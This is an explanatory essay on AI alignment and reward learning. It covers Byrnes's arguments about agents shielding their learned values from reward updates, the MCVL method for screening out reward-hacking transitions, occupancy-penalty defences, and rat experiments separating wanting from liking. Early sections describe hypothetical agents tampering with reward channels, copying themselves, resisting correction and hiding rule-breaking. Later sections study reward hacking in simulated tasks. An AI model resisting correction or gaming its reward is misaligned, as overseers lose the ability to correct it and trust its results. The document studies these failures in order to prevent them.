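In Turner's essay, Quintin Pope remarks that an AI would probably want control of the reward button anyway, to prevent unwanted changes to its values. So both sides can expect an agent to interfere with the reward channel, either to get the highest reward, as Cohen's agent would, or to keep valuing something other than reward.

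The same point comes up in a discussion under *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, where one commenter argues that a cleaning robot that judges plans by its current values won't break its camera, because that would leave more trash lying around. Another replies that this depends on what the robot values, and that tampering with the reward channel is a perfect way for it to preserve its current values.

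This resembles Omohundro's argument that an agent will protect its goals, except that here the agent protects its learned values from the reward function that trains them. Byrnes expects the planner to sabotage the demon by default, though not to protect every desire. Someone who prefers chocolate ice cream may not mind coming to prefer strawberry, but would mind very much if they gradually stopped loving their children.

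Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, describes several ways an agent could prevent changes to what it wants. In "deliberate incomplete exploration", the agent avoids experiences that would change its desires, which is why Byrnes avoids cigarettes. If the agent never has the experience, it never receives the reward that would trigger the update. An AI could also lower its own learning rate, inspect updates and undo the ones it doesn't like, or build a successor with different learning code.

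People sometimes change how rewarding something is. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes gives the example of alcoholics who take disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant. Their value function rates drinking as bad, and they change their reward function to match.

This behaviour can help programmers by protecting an agent's good values from corruption, but it can also stop them from correcting bad ones. Ordinary learning may not fix bad values, because the demon acts only after the agent has acted. If the agent has already copied itself to another computer or rewritten its reward function, the correction comes too late.

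An agent's incentive to protect its desires is strongest for desires about the distant future. Someone leading a years-long nuclear disarmament project would refuse a drug that made them content with the world as it is, because the project would then fail. An agent has less reason to protect desires about the present moment. One commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* imagines a person who hates walking through a smelly passage on the way to work and would happily wear a mask that blocks the smell. Similarly, an agent with long-term plans might remove or work around an immediate dislike of misleading people.

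Byrnes doesn't think this outcome is certain. People often welcome changes in their desires and see themselves as growing wiser, and an AI might come to like being correctable. The same commenter doubts that much more capable agents will be like people in this way, because most people don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them. The human example shows that an agent can have long-term goals and still accept some changes, but it doesn't show that training will reliably produce such an agent.

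### Too much updating and too little

In a 2025 essay, Byrnes describes a dilemma about how long an AI's desires should keep changing through learning. The AI has to keep learning facts, such as that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, but it could in principle stop learning new desires. If it doesn't stop, its desires will match the reward function more closely, including the function's mistakes. For instance, if human approval counts as reward, the AI may learn to want approval that it gets by threatening people. Byrnes expects this pressure towards specification gaming to grow as learning continues.

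If the updates stop, any mistakes in the agent's desires remain. Byrnes attributes goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent pursues the wrong goal in new situations, to failing to update desires, and specification gaming to updating them in the wrong direction. A planner with frozen desires could still be very capable, because it can find new ways to get what it already wants.

In ordinary machine learning, stopping training early can prevent a model from fitting random noise, because the real pattern is often simpler and the model learns it first. Byrnes doubts that this works for desires. An agent needs to understand what people believe both to avoid misleading them and to avoid getting caught misleading them. Getting caught is more directly connected to the visible annoyance that brings a penalty, so the agent may learn to avoid that first, in which case there would be no point in training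 when its desires were right.

Stopping also makes the agent harder to predict, because its final desires may depend on the order of its training or even on a random seed. Byrnes considers this minor compared with what happens when the agent meets something new. For example, designers might give it a lasting desire for human flourishing. The agent's concept of flourishing is a bundle of associations, and a new technology might fit some and violate others.

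A person could keep thinking about the technology and notice how they felt about it, but an agent with frozen desires has no such reactions to guide it. Depending on its code, it might form a preference almost at random or reject everything unfamiliar. It might also replace its old concepts with new ones that start out neutral, and so stop caring about flourishing.

Byrnes thinks people underestimate this problem because they use "human flourishing" partly as another word for "good". When they decide whether something counts as flourishing, they draw on all their moral reactions, so the concept seems to extend easily to new cases. The agent may have learned the same concept without having those reactions.

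One commenter objects that language models already make sensible moral judgements about unfamiliar cases, and that people learn much of their morality from culture and reasoning. Byrnes agrees that current language models are "basically fine" but credits this mainly to their training on human text, and expects reinforcement learning to have more influence on later systems. Byrnes also argues that science-fiction cases aren't new to models trained on so much science fiction. The dilemma is therefore more serious for agents that learn mainly from reward than for models that start by imitating people.

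Another commenter points out that an agent can have the problems of too much and too little updating at once, so there may be no safe amount in between. It might have learned to exploit its supervisor's blind spots in familiar tasks but have no useful values for unfamiliar ones. Stopping the updates at a better time wouldn't fix both problems, which is why Byrnes is more interested in blocking some updates and allowing others.

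### Rewards that depend on what the agent is thinking

Designers can let reward depend on the agent's thoughts. Byrnes calls a reward function behaviourist if it instead depends only on visible behaviour and the state of the world. Under such a function, an AI that breaks a rule without getting caught receives no penalty. If breaking the rule helps it succeed, it learns that undetected rule-breaking is good, and may gradually move on to more serious violations.

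Byrnes compares this with an imaginary person who receives a series of offers from an all-powerful being called Omega. On the first day, the person can press a button that puts a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye and permanently protects 100,000 people from HIV. By the tenth day, the button would destroy a planet of billions of peaceful aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea. Byrnes would press the button on the first day and refuse on the tenth, even though nobody would ever find out.

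Byrnes argues that thinking about the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant, so the person receives a negative reward for the thought even though nobody sees the act. But this doesn't explain why people don't gradually lose their compassion for those they never meet.

Byrnes suggests that the brain has a learned detector for thoughts about other people. The detector learns when the senses pick up a real person, such as through a face or a voice. When nobody is there, its learning rate falls to zero, but it still responds to thoughts about people. Compassion can therefore extend to distant strangers, or even aliens, and their absence doesn't weaken it. This hypothesis about the brain has not been established.

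Blocking updates in this way can also preserve mistakes. Someone with a fear of spiders may meet thousands of harmless ones without becoming less afraid, because the thought of a spider produces alarm, which seems to confirm the danger. Byrnes considers rewards that depend on the agent's thoughts necessary for safe reinforcement learning, but not sufficient. Curiosity is one such reward, and he thinks it makes misalignment worse.

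The 2021 essay describes a related design that could give people more control. Learned predictors estimate a plan's effects, such as how much food it will bring, and a simpler function turns those estimates into desirability. The function adds points to plans that lead to food when an animal is hungry and subtracts points when the animal is full. A supervisor might be able to change an AI's priorities just as quickly, without waiting for new rewards to retrain every value. However, Byrnes doesn't have a specific plan for which estimates to use or how to train them.

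In the discussion of the 2025 essay, a commenter suspects that at least 1% to 5% of people would keep pressing Omega's button. The commenter thinks that people behave well largely because they depend on one another and might get caught, and that a powerful AI might have neither constraint. Another commenter points out that for most of history, people lived alongside slavery without objecting to it. Byrnes accepts these points and uses human compassion only to show that such motives are possible, not that they are common or reliable.

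An agent might also learn to avoid the thoughts that bring a penalty. The commenter who described the smelly passage suggests that an agent could find a way to represent a plan without setting off its aversion. It could then carry out a misleading plan without thinking of it as misleading.

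## Screening each update with a frozen reward model and value function

An agent can avoid an experience because learning from it would change what it wants, as Byrnes does with cigarettes. A designer can get a similar effect by letting the agent have the experience and deciding afterwards whether to train on it. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) presents one such method, MCVL. It predicts how training on a new experience would change the agent's behaviour, and discards the experience if the new behaviour would score worse by the agent's present standards. MCVL applies current-reward optimisation to agents that learn values by trial and error, using a learned reward model and value function in place of the true reward code.

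### How the screening works

MCVL needs a learner that stores its experiences in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. Each stored experience, or transition, consists of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. Opryshko and colleagues used DDQN, a version of Q-learning with neural networks, for small grids, and TD3, an actor-critic method, for simulated robots. They added a reward model trained on the observed rewards. When a new transition arrives, the program does the following:

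1. It compares the reward with the reward model's prediction. If they nearly agree, it stores the transition without further checks.
2. If they disagree, it makes two copies of the agent's networks. It trains one on the existing buffer and the other on the buffer plus the new transition, with the same number of updates for each.
3. It runs the two resulting policies from the same starting states and gives each a bootstrapped return, using the agent's present reward model and value function.
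4. It stores the transition if the policy that learned from it scores at least as high as the other. Otherwise it discards the transition and resets the environment.

The reward model and value function are frozen only during the comparison. Afterwards, they continue to learn from the transitions in the buffer, so the agent's standards can change over time.

In a task called Box Moving, the agent walks up and down a corridor and steps on arrows to move a box, which it should move up. A faulty tile at the bottom gives 5 points whenever the agent steps on it, but an agent that keeps returning to the tile also steps on down arrows along the way. The reward model learned in a version of the corridor without the fault, so the first 5 points don't match its prediction, which triggers a check. The copy that trains on this transition learns to go back to the tile. The frozen reward model doesn't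 count the extra points, so it scores this copy lower for moving the box down, and the program discards the transition.

In another version, the agent can collect the 5 points while still moving the box up. MCVL admitted every transition in this version and learned the best policy. MCVL can therefore accept an unexpected reward if pursuing it doesn't interfere with what the agent already values.

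### The guarantee

Suppose the evaluator's score for each of the two policies is within ε of the policy's true return, meaning its return under the intended reward. If learning from the transition would lower the true return by more than 2ε, MCVL will reject it. The threshold is 2ε because the evaluator might score the better policy ε too low and the worse one ε too high. For the same reason, MCVL never rejects a transition that would raise the true return by more than 2ε.

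Opryshko and colleagues also bound ε itself:

ε ≤ (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) · ε_R + γⁿ · ε_Q

Here n is the length of the rollouts, ε_R is the reward model's largest error for any state and action, and ε_Q is the value function's largest error. Both errors are measured against the intended reward. With γ = 0.9, n = 10, ε_R = 0.1 and ε_Q = 2, the reward model contributes 0.65 and the value function 0.70. The total is about 1.35, so the guarantee covers only losses above about 2.7. Other rollout lengths give different thresholds:

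| Rollout length | From reward-model error | From value-function error | MCVL must reject losses above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.80 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 2.1 |

Longer rollouts help whenever ε_Q is greater than ε_R/(1 − γ), which is 1 in this example. But the threshold would be 2 even with an endless rollout, because the reward model's errors add up.

In the grid experiments, the value estimate at the end of the rollout had a weight of 0.95³⁰, or about 0.21. For two of the simulated robots, the weight was 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so the evaluation depended almost entirely on the reward model.

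The guarantee is hard to apply in practice because ε_R is the largest error anywhere, including in states where hacking happens, and hack-free data can't be used to measure the error there. Suppose the reward model assigns +10 to a rock whose intended reward is −1. Then ε_R is at least 11, and in the example with 10-step rollouts the guarantee covers only losses above about 145. If the intended rewards lie between −1 and 1, no policy can lose more than 20, so the guarantee doesn't cover any possible loss.

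The bound also assumes an exact world model and enough rollouts to average out chance. It covers only one comparison, so it doesn't limit the total from many small losses. The real threshold for a single comparison is probably lower than 2ε, because the same evaluator scores both policies from the same starting states and many of its errors cancel.

### Seven tasks

The experiments used four grids and three robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In each task, the agent could earn reward without doing what the designer intended:

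| Task | Intended behaviour | Flaw in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move a box up | A tile pays 5 points |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without crossing a punishment cell | The cell costs less when no supervisor is present |
| Tomato Watering | Water tomatoes as they dry out | A bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Put diamonds in the goal area | A switch changes the reward for a rock from −1 to +10 |
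| Reacher | Move a robot arm to a target | Holding the arm in one small area for 15 steps pays 50 points |
| Ant | Walk forward | Hitting the ground hard at speed pays a bonus |
| HalfCheetah | Run forward | Dropping the front of the body at speed pays a bonus |

Opryshko and colleagues ran each method with 10 random seeds. They compared MCVL with the same learner without screening, an "oracle" trained on the true reward, and a frozen policy that stopped learning after the initial training. The unscreened learners hacked the reward, while MCVL ended with true performance comparable to the oracle's in all seven tasks. The frozen policy did much worse than MCVL on the robot tasks, so MCVL didn't succeed there just by preventing the agent from changing.

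MCVL also reached good performance sooner than the oracle in Box Moving, Absent Supervisor and Tomato Watering. The researchers suggest that rejecting transitions that would cause large changes early in training may act as a kind of curriculum. On HalfCheetah, its average was slightly below the oracle's, perhaps because it rejected some harmless transitions or reset the environment too often. The difference was within the margin of error.

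### Hack-free starting data

Before screening begins, the reward model and value function need data in which the agent isn't hacking the reward, because otherwise they can't distinguish hacking from real progress. For the grids, the researchers collected this data in versions without the flaw. For the robots, they used random movements in the ordinary environment, because a robot moving at random is unlikely to run fast enough or hold still long enough to trigger the bonus.

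In Box Moving, MCVL without initial training did no better than the unscreened learner. With 100 training steps in the safe version, some of the 10 runs avoided the hack, and with 300 steps, all 10 did. Most of those agents hadn't yet learned the best policy for the safe version, so the evaluator could detect a bad change before the agent was good at the task.

*Countdown-Code* (2026), which studies language models, also found that clean starting data helps. Removing all examples of hacking from a model's initial training data before reinforcement learning kept the hacking rate below 20% and preserved the model's performance on the real task.

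But the starting data must also resemble the situations the agent will meet later. When Opryshko and colleagues increased the number of supervisors on the screen from 1 to 10, MCVL detected hacks less consistently, even though the change was purely visual. The reward model's predictions were often very inaccurate in the unfamiliar scene. Removing two walls, which opened a new route to the goal, also made detection less reliable.

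### Separating the reward model from new rewards

The researchers tested how much the screening itself contributes by removing it and freezing the reward model after the initial training. The policy and value function still learned from every transition, but using the frozen model's predicted rewards instead of the observed ones.

This simpler agent matched the oracle in five of the seven tasks, where a separate reward model that never learned from the hack was enough protection. The exceptions were Tomato Watering and Absent Supervisor. In Absent Supervisor, 9 of the simpler agent's 10 runs did worse than the oracle's worst run, while MCVL stayed at the oracle's level. The simpler agent had no way to correct the errors in its frozen model.

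The frozen model also caused occasional failures in tasks where it did well on average. In one run on Ant, the agent found errors in the model and drove its predicted return far above what it could achieve, while its true performance collapsed. Bakshi and Bose found something similar when they made a planner search hard against a learned reward.

The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the check, because MCVL also keeps updating its reward model. The two features depend on each other. Without the check, these updates would soon train the reward model to predict the hacking bonus too.

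A stricter filter without forecasts did worse than MCVL in Box Moving. It discarded every transition whose reward differed too much from the prediction, which removed useful information as well as hacks, and the agent never reached the best policy. A surprising reward can come from a flaw in the reward function or from something the agent has yet to learn about the task, and the forecasts help MCVL distinguish the two.

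### Separating the judge from the learner

A reward model and a value function aren't enough to prevent hacking if they change along with the policy. One tested version trained on each transition first and then compared the policies before and after a single update, but it didn't reliably prevent hacking.

In Box Moving, a single update after the 5-point reward barely changes what the agent does, so the check detects no problem. The agent starts returning to the tile only after its value function has come to rate the tile highly. By then, the reward model has also learned to predict the 5 points, so both evaluators give the new behaviour a high score.

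MCVL avoids this by letting a copy of the agent learn the hack while the original evaluators stay fixed. The copy needs enough training for its behaviour to change noticeably. The researchers used 500 updates per forecast in Box Moving, 5,000 to 7,500 in the other grids and 10,000 for the robots. With too few updates in Box Moving, the agent still learned the hack, but more slowly.

The second copy, which trains without the new transition, was also necessary. In early trials, the researchers compared the copy trained on the transition with the current policy instead. That copy sometimes scored higher only because it had trained for longer, so the program admitted harmful transitions.

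Short rollouts also caused mistakes. A good policy sometimes had to pass through several low-reward states before reaching a better one, and a hacking policy that stayed still could look better if the rollout ended before then.

The researchers also tried keeping harmful transitions in the buffer with a large negative reward. This worked less well than discarding them, because the penalties stopped the forecasting copies from learning to hack, so the program could no longer predict where a similar transition would lead. In *Countdown-Code*, by contrast, penalties reduced hacking and let true performance keep improving. Its training process could detect hacks directly and didn't have to forecast them.

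### A false view of the world

In Tomato Watering, the bucket works much like a delusion box, since standing on it makes every tomato look watered to the agent. If the forecasts include this illusion, the frozen reward model gives the agent the maximum reward for standing there.

MCVL prevented this hack only when the researchers gave it a world model that tracked the real tomatoes. They compare this to a person in virtual reality who still knows where they physically are. Such a world model is the hardest part of a solution to input tampering, and for this task the researchers supplied it.

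All the main experiments used the environment's true dynamics for scoring rather than learned predictions. MCVL also matched the oracle in Box Moving when it used a world model trained on 50 episodes of random exploration. The model can make some mistakes as long as it ranks the two policies correctly. But Box Moving is a very simple task, and a learned model of Tomato Watering might also learn the illusion.

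### Hacks the evaluator already values

MCVL can't reject a hack that its evaluator scores highly. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect boosts repeatedly instead of following the track. If the starting data includes rewards for boosts, the reward model learns to score them highly. The reward for collecting another boost then matches the reward model's prediction, so the transition enters the buffer without a check. Even if the program did check it, the policy that collected more boosts would score higher.

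The Lego task would probably cause the same problem, because a reward model trained on its rewards would score flipping the block highly. MCVL is best suited to flaws that the agent first meets after it has learned something close to the intended reward. Like other current-reward optimisation, it can't repair a reward function that was wrong from the start.

A hack can also go unchecked if its reward is too close to the prediction to count as a surprise. For the grids and Reacher, with rewards scaled to between −1 and 1, the program checked a transition only if the reward differed from the prediction by at least 0.05. Designers can set this threshold to zero, but then the program has to check every transition.

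The screening could also reject a real correction. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives high rewards for rocks, and the designers change the reward function to favour diamonds. The new rewards would differ from what the agent predicted. A copy that learned from them would gather fewer rocks, so the old evaluator would score it lower and the program would discard the new experience. The agent wouldn't avoid the designers, as a considering agent might, but it wouldn't learn from their correction unless they switched off the screening or retrained the evaluator. None of the seven tasks includes a correction like this.

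MCVL also doesn't stop an agent from hacking once by accident, because it screens the agent's updates rather than its actions. The researchers reset the environment after each rejection, partly because the program could miss a second hack in the same episode. Outside a simulation, designers may not be able to undo the first hack.

### The cost of forecasting

Each check requires two rounds of training and many rollouts, which with the settings for Ant means 20,000 updates and 200,000 simulated steps. The program saves time by checking only surprising transitions, but training still took 1.8 times as long on Reacher, 3.0 times on Ant and 4.2 times on HalfCheetah, where the average rose from 65 minutes to 272. These networks had only two hidden layers of 256 units, and copying and retraining a large language model for each surprising reward would take far more computation.

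Another kind of forecast takes less compute and predicts the outcome of a whole training run. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) simulate how often a language model will give correct, hacking or other answers to each prompt as training continues. They fitted their simulator to 10 training runs of a small model, then used it to predict when hacking would make up half of a larger model's answers. For eight new training setups, the typical prediction was off by about 11%. Developers can use such forecasts to choose a safer order of training tasks, but the simulator needs a separate detector to identify hacks and doesn't screen individual experiences.

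### Staying close to a trusted policy

A more common defence is to keep the agent's behaviour close to that of a trusted policy. Developers of language models usually do this by penalising changes in the model's output probabilities. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that for tasks with many steps it is better to penalise changes in the policy's occupancy measure, which is how often it visits each state and takes each action there. A small change in an insulin dose, for example, can gradually lead to very different blood sugar levels.

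Their method, called ORPO, maximises

J(π) − λ√χ²

where J(π) is the observed return and χ² measures how far the policy's occupancy is from the trusted policy's. If an agent raises the time it spends in one of two states from 40% to 50%, χ² is about 0.04. If it raises it from 1% to 50%, χ² is about 24. The penalty therefore falls mostly on behaviour that is rare under the trusted policy, where the observed reward is least likely to match the intended one. The setting λ controls the size of the penalty.

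Opryshko and colleagues argue that this can also rule out good behaviour. Suppose the trusted policy gets a reward of 10, the best honest policy gets 20 and a hacking policy gets 100, and that √χ² is 2 for the honest policy and 4 for the hacking one. The honest policy beats the trusted one only if λ is below 5, but it beats the hacking policy only if λ is above 40, so no value of λ makes it beat both. If the hacking policy's reward were 25 instead, any λ between 2.5 and 5 would work.

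They looked for a suitable λ in their four grids, using two ways of measuring distance and two ways of turning Q-values into policies. They never found one in Rocks and Diamonds. They found one in at most 30% of runs in Tomato Watering, at most 60% in Box Moving, and 40% to 100% in Absent Supervisor.

The researchers only ranked three existing policies and didn't train any agents with the penalty, so this test isn't a full comparison of the two methods. Some other policy might avoid the hack and still improve on the trusted one. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents on their own version of the tomato task, the occupancy penalty gave a true return of 9.17, compared with 5.86 for the trusted policy, 2.35 for an agent trained without the penalty, and 8.54 for an agent trained on the true reward. The pandemic simulation fits the criticism better, because the best occupancy penalty raised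 the true return from −12.26 to −10.24, while training on the true reward reached −2.65.

Those results use the λ that gave the highest true reward on each task. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that designers can't choose λ this way when they don't know the true reward. They also found that agents trained with ORPO still visited some states that the trusted policy rarely or never reached, because the network that estimates occupancy was undertrained. Their alternative trains the agent against the worst reward function that has a given correlation with the observed one. It improved worst-case returns, but the designer still has to estimate the correlation.

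Both approaches depend on something the designer already trusts. ORPO needs a sensible starting policy, while MCVL needs data that teaches its evaluator roughly the right reward. The data can be easier to get than the policy. On Ant and HalfCheetah, random movements were enough for MCVL to evaluate later changes, even though they would make a poor model for how a robot should walk.

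## What brains show when wanting, liking and prediction come apart

Animal brains also contain several evaluators, and neuroscientists can change one while the others stay the same. In their experiments, rats chased a cue for something they had only ever found disgusting. Other rats responded more strongly to a cue for sugar but showed no sign of finding the sugar itself more pleasant.

### Liking, wanting and learning

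The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson divide reward into three parts. Researchers measure each part differently in rats:

| Part | What it is | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | The pleasure a reward gives when it arrives | Tongue protrusions and paw licks for pleasant tastes, gapes and headshakes for nasty ones |
| Wanting, or incentive salience | The pull of a reward, or of a cue for it | How eagerly the rat approaches, sniffs, nibbles or works |
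| Learning | What the rat knows about which cues predict which rewards | How its responses change as a cue and a reward keep occurring together |

Writers often put "wanting" in quotation marks because this kind of wanting doesn't require a conscious goal. A person can feel drawn to something they have decided to avoid.

In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, Berridge and Robinson attribute wanting to large, robust brain systems that use the chemical messenger dopamine, and liking to smaller, more fragile systems that don't depend on it. In an earlier review, *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), they tested how much of the response to reward survives when the brain loses its dopamine. They concluded that dopamine produces neither pleasure nor reward learning, but may produce wanting.

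*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment that separated prediction, wanting and liking in time. Rats learned that two cues always came in sequence before a taste of sugar. The first cue gave the most new information about the sugar, the second came just before the sugar and attracted the rats most, and the sugar itself gave the pleasure. Some of the rats then received repeated high doses of amphetamine, which stimulates dopamine systems, followed by a month's break.

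The researchers recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region that passes on signals about wanting. Both the earlier doses and a dose on the day of the test increased firing, mainly in response to the second cue. The drug therefore seems to have raised wanting without raising prediction or pleasure to the same degree, although firing in one region is only indirect evidence of any of them.

### A cue for something disgusting

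Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether a change in the body could make a repulsive cue attractive before any new learning. They fitted 12 rats with tubes that delivered liquid into the mouth. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then the rat got a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect. The rats soon learned to nibble the sugar lever and turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

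After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic the body's signals of severe salt shortage, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any liquid. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed and gnawed it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever much as before and still ignored the third lever.

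The researchers gave the rats the salt water again only after this. Signs of liking were 40 times as common as on any previous day, and signs of disgust fell by more than half. Five days later, when the rats' salt levels were back to normal, the lever attracted them much less, even though they had liked the very salty water the last time they tasted it.

This experiment separates wanting from learned value, but not from liking. Seeing the lever also made more than 80% of the rats show some of the tongue and paw movements that go with pleasant tastes. So both wanting and liking seem to have changed before the rats had enjoyed the salt water.

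In other rats, the researchers measured Fos, a protein that builds up in recently active neurons. When rats short of salt saw the lever, Fos rose by 1,700% in part of the nucleus accumbens, which receives dopamine from the midbrain. Salt shortage alone had a much smaller effect, so the response depended on both the lever and the shortage.

### The κ model

The idea that needs change the appeal of cues is older than these experiments. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) traces it to the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates. Food tastes better to a hungry person, and Toates suggested that hunger changes the pull of food cues in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into a formula:

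Ṽ(sₜ) = r̃(rₜ, κ) + γV(sₜ₊₁)

Here Ṽ is the cue's motivational pull, rₜ is the learned reward that goes with the cue, and γV(sₜ₊₁) is the discounted value of what comes next. The factor κ (kappa) represents the current state of the body or brain, such as hunger, salt shortage or the effect of a drug. The function r̃ has a multiplicative form and an additive one:

r̃(rₜ, κ) = κrₜ

r̃(rₜ, κ) = rₜ + log κ

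When κ is 1, both forms give the ordinary TD value. In one of the paper's simulations, a cue for intense salt gradually acquires a value of about −1.25. A change in κ then alters its pull immediately, with no further learning:

| κ | Pull with the additive form | Pull with the multiplicative form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| 2 | −0.56 | −2.51 |
| 4 | +0.13 | −5.01 |
| 5 | +0.36 | −6.27 |

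With natural logarithms, the additive form makes the cue attractive once κ passes about 3.5, while the multiplicative form only makes it more repulsive. A negative κ would make the cue attractive in the multiplicative form, but it would also reverse the animal's preferences. If weak, medium and strong salt have values of −1, −2 and −3, multiplying by −1 makes the strongest salt the best. Adding 4 makes all three attractive and leaves the weakest the most attractive, which Zhang and colleagues consider more realistic.

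Each need has its own κ, which is why a shortage of salt didn't make the sugar lever more attractive. The learned value, V, stays the same. The paper describes this as a firewall that keeps temporary changes in an animal's needs from altering what it has learned.

κ also affects only the reward that goes directly with the current cue. Suppose the sugar in the two-cue experiment is worth 10, γ is 0.9, and amphetamine doubles κ from 1 to 2. The first cue's pull stays at 9, while the second cue's rises from 10 to 20. This fits the pattern of firing in the ventral pallidum.

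The formula describes these results better than it explains them, because it doesn't determine κ in advance, and Zhang and colleagues chose the additive form for salt because the cue's value had changed sign. The formula also leaves out how the brain links a particular lever to the need for salt.

### Why stored values can't produce the change

A TD learner stores one number for each cue. After 50 unpleasant squirts, the number for the salt lever is negative, but it doesn't record that the unpleasant thing was salt. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) concludes that an animal with only such values would have kept avoiding the lever until it tasted salt again in its new state. "Pavlovian" refers to learning that a cue predicts an event that happens whatever the animal does.

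An ordinary planner would also have failed. It could predict that salt follows the lever, but its reward model, learned from the same 50 squirts, would still score salt as disgusting. The rats needed to predict the salt and then evaluate it by their current need. Dayan and Berridge call this a model-based form of Pavlovian learning.

*Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (Byrnes, 2020) argues that any agent that learns about its reward function only from past rewards, as MuZero does, could not behave as the rats did. An agent that could run its true reward function on an imagined taste of salt could, but Byrnes doubts that brains work this way, because the real reward depends on hormones, pain receptors and other signals that an animal can't simply compute for an imagined situation.

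Animals learn little about a new cue when an earlier cue already predicts the reward, an effect called blocking. Dayan and Berridge cite a study in which blocking weakened when the reward changed to a different one of equal value. This is further evidence that cues carry information about which reward is coming, because the switch should have made no difference if the earlier cue had predicted only a value.

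They also suggest that long training can make a prediction less specific. An animal might come to expect "something juicy" instead of watermelon, and then keep responding to a cue for watermelon after watermelon has made it ill. Psychologists usually treat this persistence as evidence of stored values, but a planner with a vague prediction could behave the same way.

### Rats that needed experience first

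Rats don't always adjust so quickly. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes (2024) compares the salt result with work by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The researchers then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. The rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain, unless they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty.

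Byrnes thinks the delay before the reward may explain the difference. The salt water arrived just as the salt lever withdrew, whereas in the other experiment the rats had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. Byrnes proposes that the brain makes a general prediction of how good a plan is, which can reach far ahead but has to be learned from experience. It also makes many specific predictions, for example that a salty taste is coming, which reach only a few seconds or a few steps ahead. Innate circuits can respond to these specific predictions according to the body's needs, so an animal can revalue an imminent reward without new experience.

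Balleine's first study fits this account. Rats that had learned to press the lever while hungry kept pressing it when they were full, but they rarely opened the flap to get the food. Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily, where he ate watermelon and later vomited from drinking too much wine. The next morning, he went looking for more watermelon and felt sick only when he got close to the stalls. Dayan and Berridge also report that cues directly before a reward adjust more readily than cues that only come before other cues.

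Byrnes leaves open other explanations. For example, the rats in the salt experiment may have been slightly short of salt at some point, eaten faintly salty food at the time, and generalised from that experience. Past experience may also explain why rats adjusted immediately when researchers repeated the thirst experiment with weaker sugar water, which perhaps tasted like the plain water they had always drunk when thirsty.

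### Wanting more without liking more

Terry Robinson and Berridge's incentive sensitisation theory of addiction is the best-known account of wanting growing without liking. According to the theory, repeated drug use makes the brain's dopamine systems oversensitive for a long time, so drug cues become more attractive even if the drug gives no more pleasure than before. Zhang and colleagues say this can cause relapse long after withdrawal has ended, in people who neither enjoy the drug much nor expect to.

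Suppose a drug is worth 2 to someone and another activity is worth 6. In the κ model, if sensitisation raises κ for the drug to 5, the drug cue has a pull of 5 × 2 = 10, so the person chooses the drug. They may still correctly predict that it will be worth only 2.

The TD learner kept walking to C after the reward had gone because its values were out of date, and a few more walks corrected them. Here the learned value is already right, so the TD error is zero. The behaviour is still drive-like, but more experience or better learning wouldn't remove it.

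The animal evidence supports the mechanism more directly than it supports the theory of human addiction. Robinson and Berridge reason that if a change in brain state can turn disgust into desire, it could make a cue for something already pleasant harder to resist. That is plausible, but their experiment used a brief salt shortage, not addictive drugs. The amphetamine experiment is closer to addiction, although the rats were responding to cues for sugar, not for the drug. The review *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* (2014) uses the same distinction, linking wanting to anticipating a reward and liking to its outcome.

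### Dopamine as a prediction error

In a rival view, dopamine neurons carry the TD error as a teaching signal, and a cue becomes attractive because earlier errors have raised its learned value. Zhang and colleagues discuss a model by McClure, Daw and Montague that equates wanting with this learned value. The model accounts well for gradual changes, such as when animals on drugs that partly block dopamine receptors stop working for rewards little by little, as if the rewards had stopped coming.

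Sudden changes are harder for this view to explain. If dopamine reflects only stored values, its response to a cue shouldn't change until the animal has experienced the cue with the altered reward. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) trained rats to expect food after a cue and then let them eat until they were full. The cue immediately triggered less dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, without any new pairing of cue and food.

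This is evidence against purely stored values, but the salt experiment is a stricter test. Rats are partly full at the end of every meal, so they may already have learned what food is worth in that state. Dayan and Berridge raise this problem for experiments with hunger and fullness, and it is one reason for using a salt shortage, which the rats had never experienced.

The finding is also compatible with dopamine signaling a prediction error, provided the prediction takes account of the body's needs. *Reward Bases* (2024) describes a model that learns a separate value for each type of reward, each with its own prediction error, and weights these values by current need. Unlike standard TD learning, the model reproduces sudden changes in dopamine activity in rats that had eaten their fill of one of two rewards.

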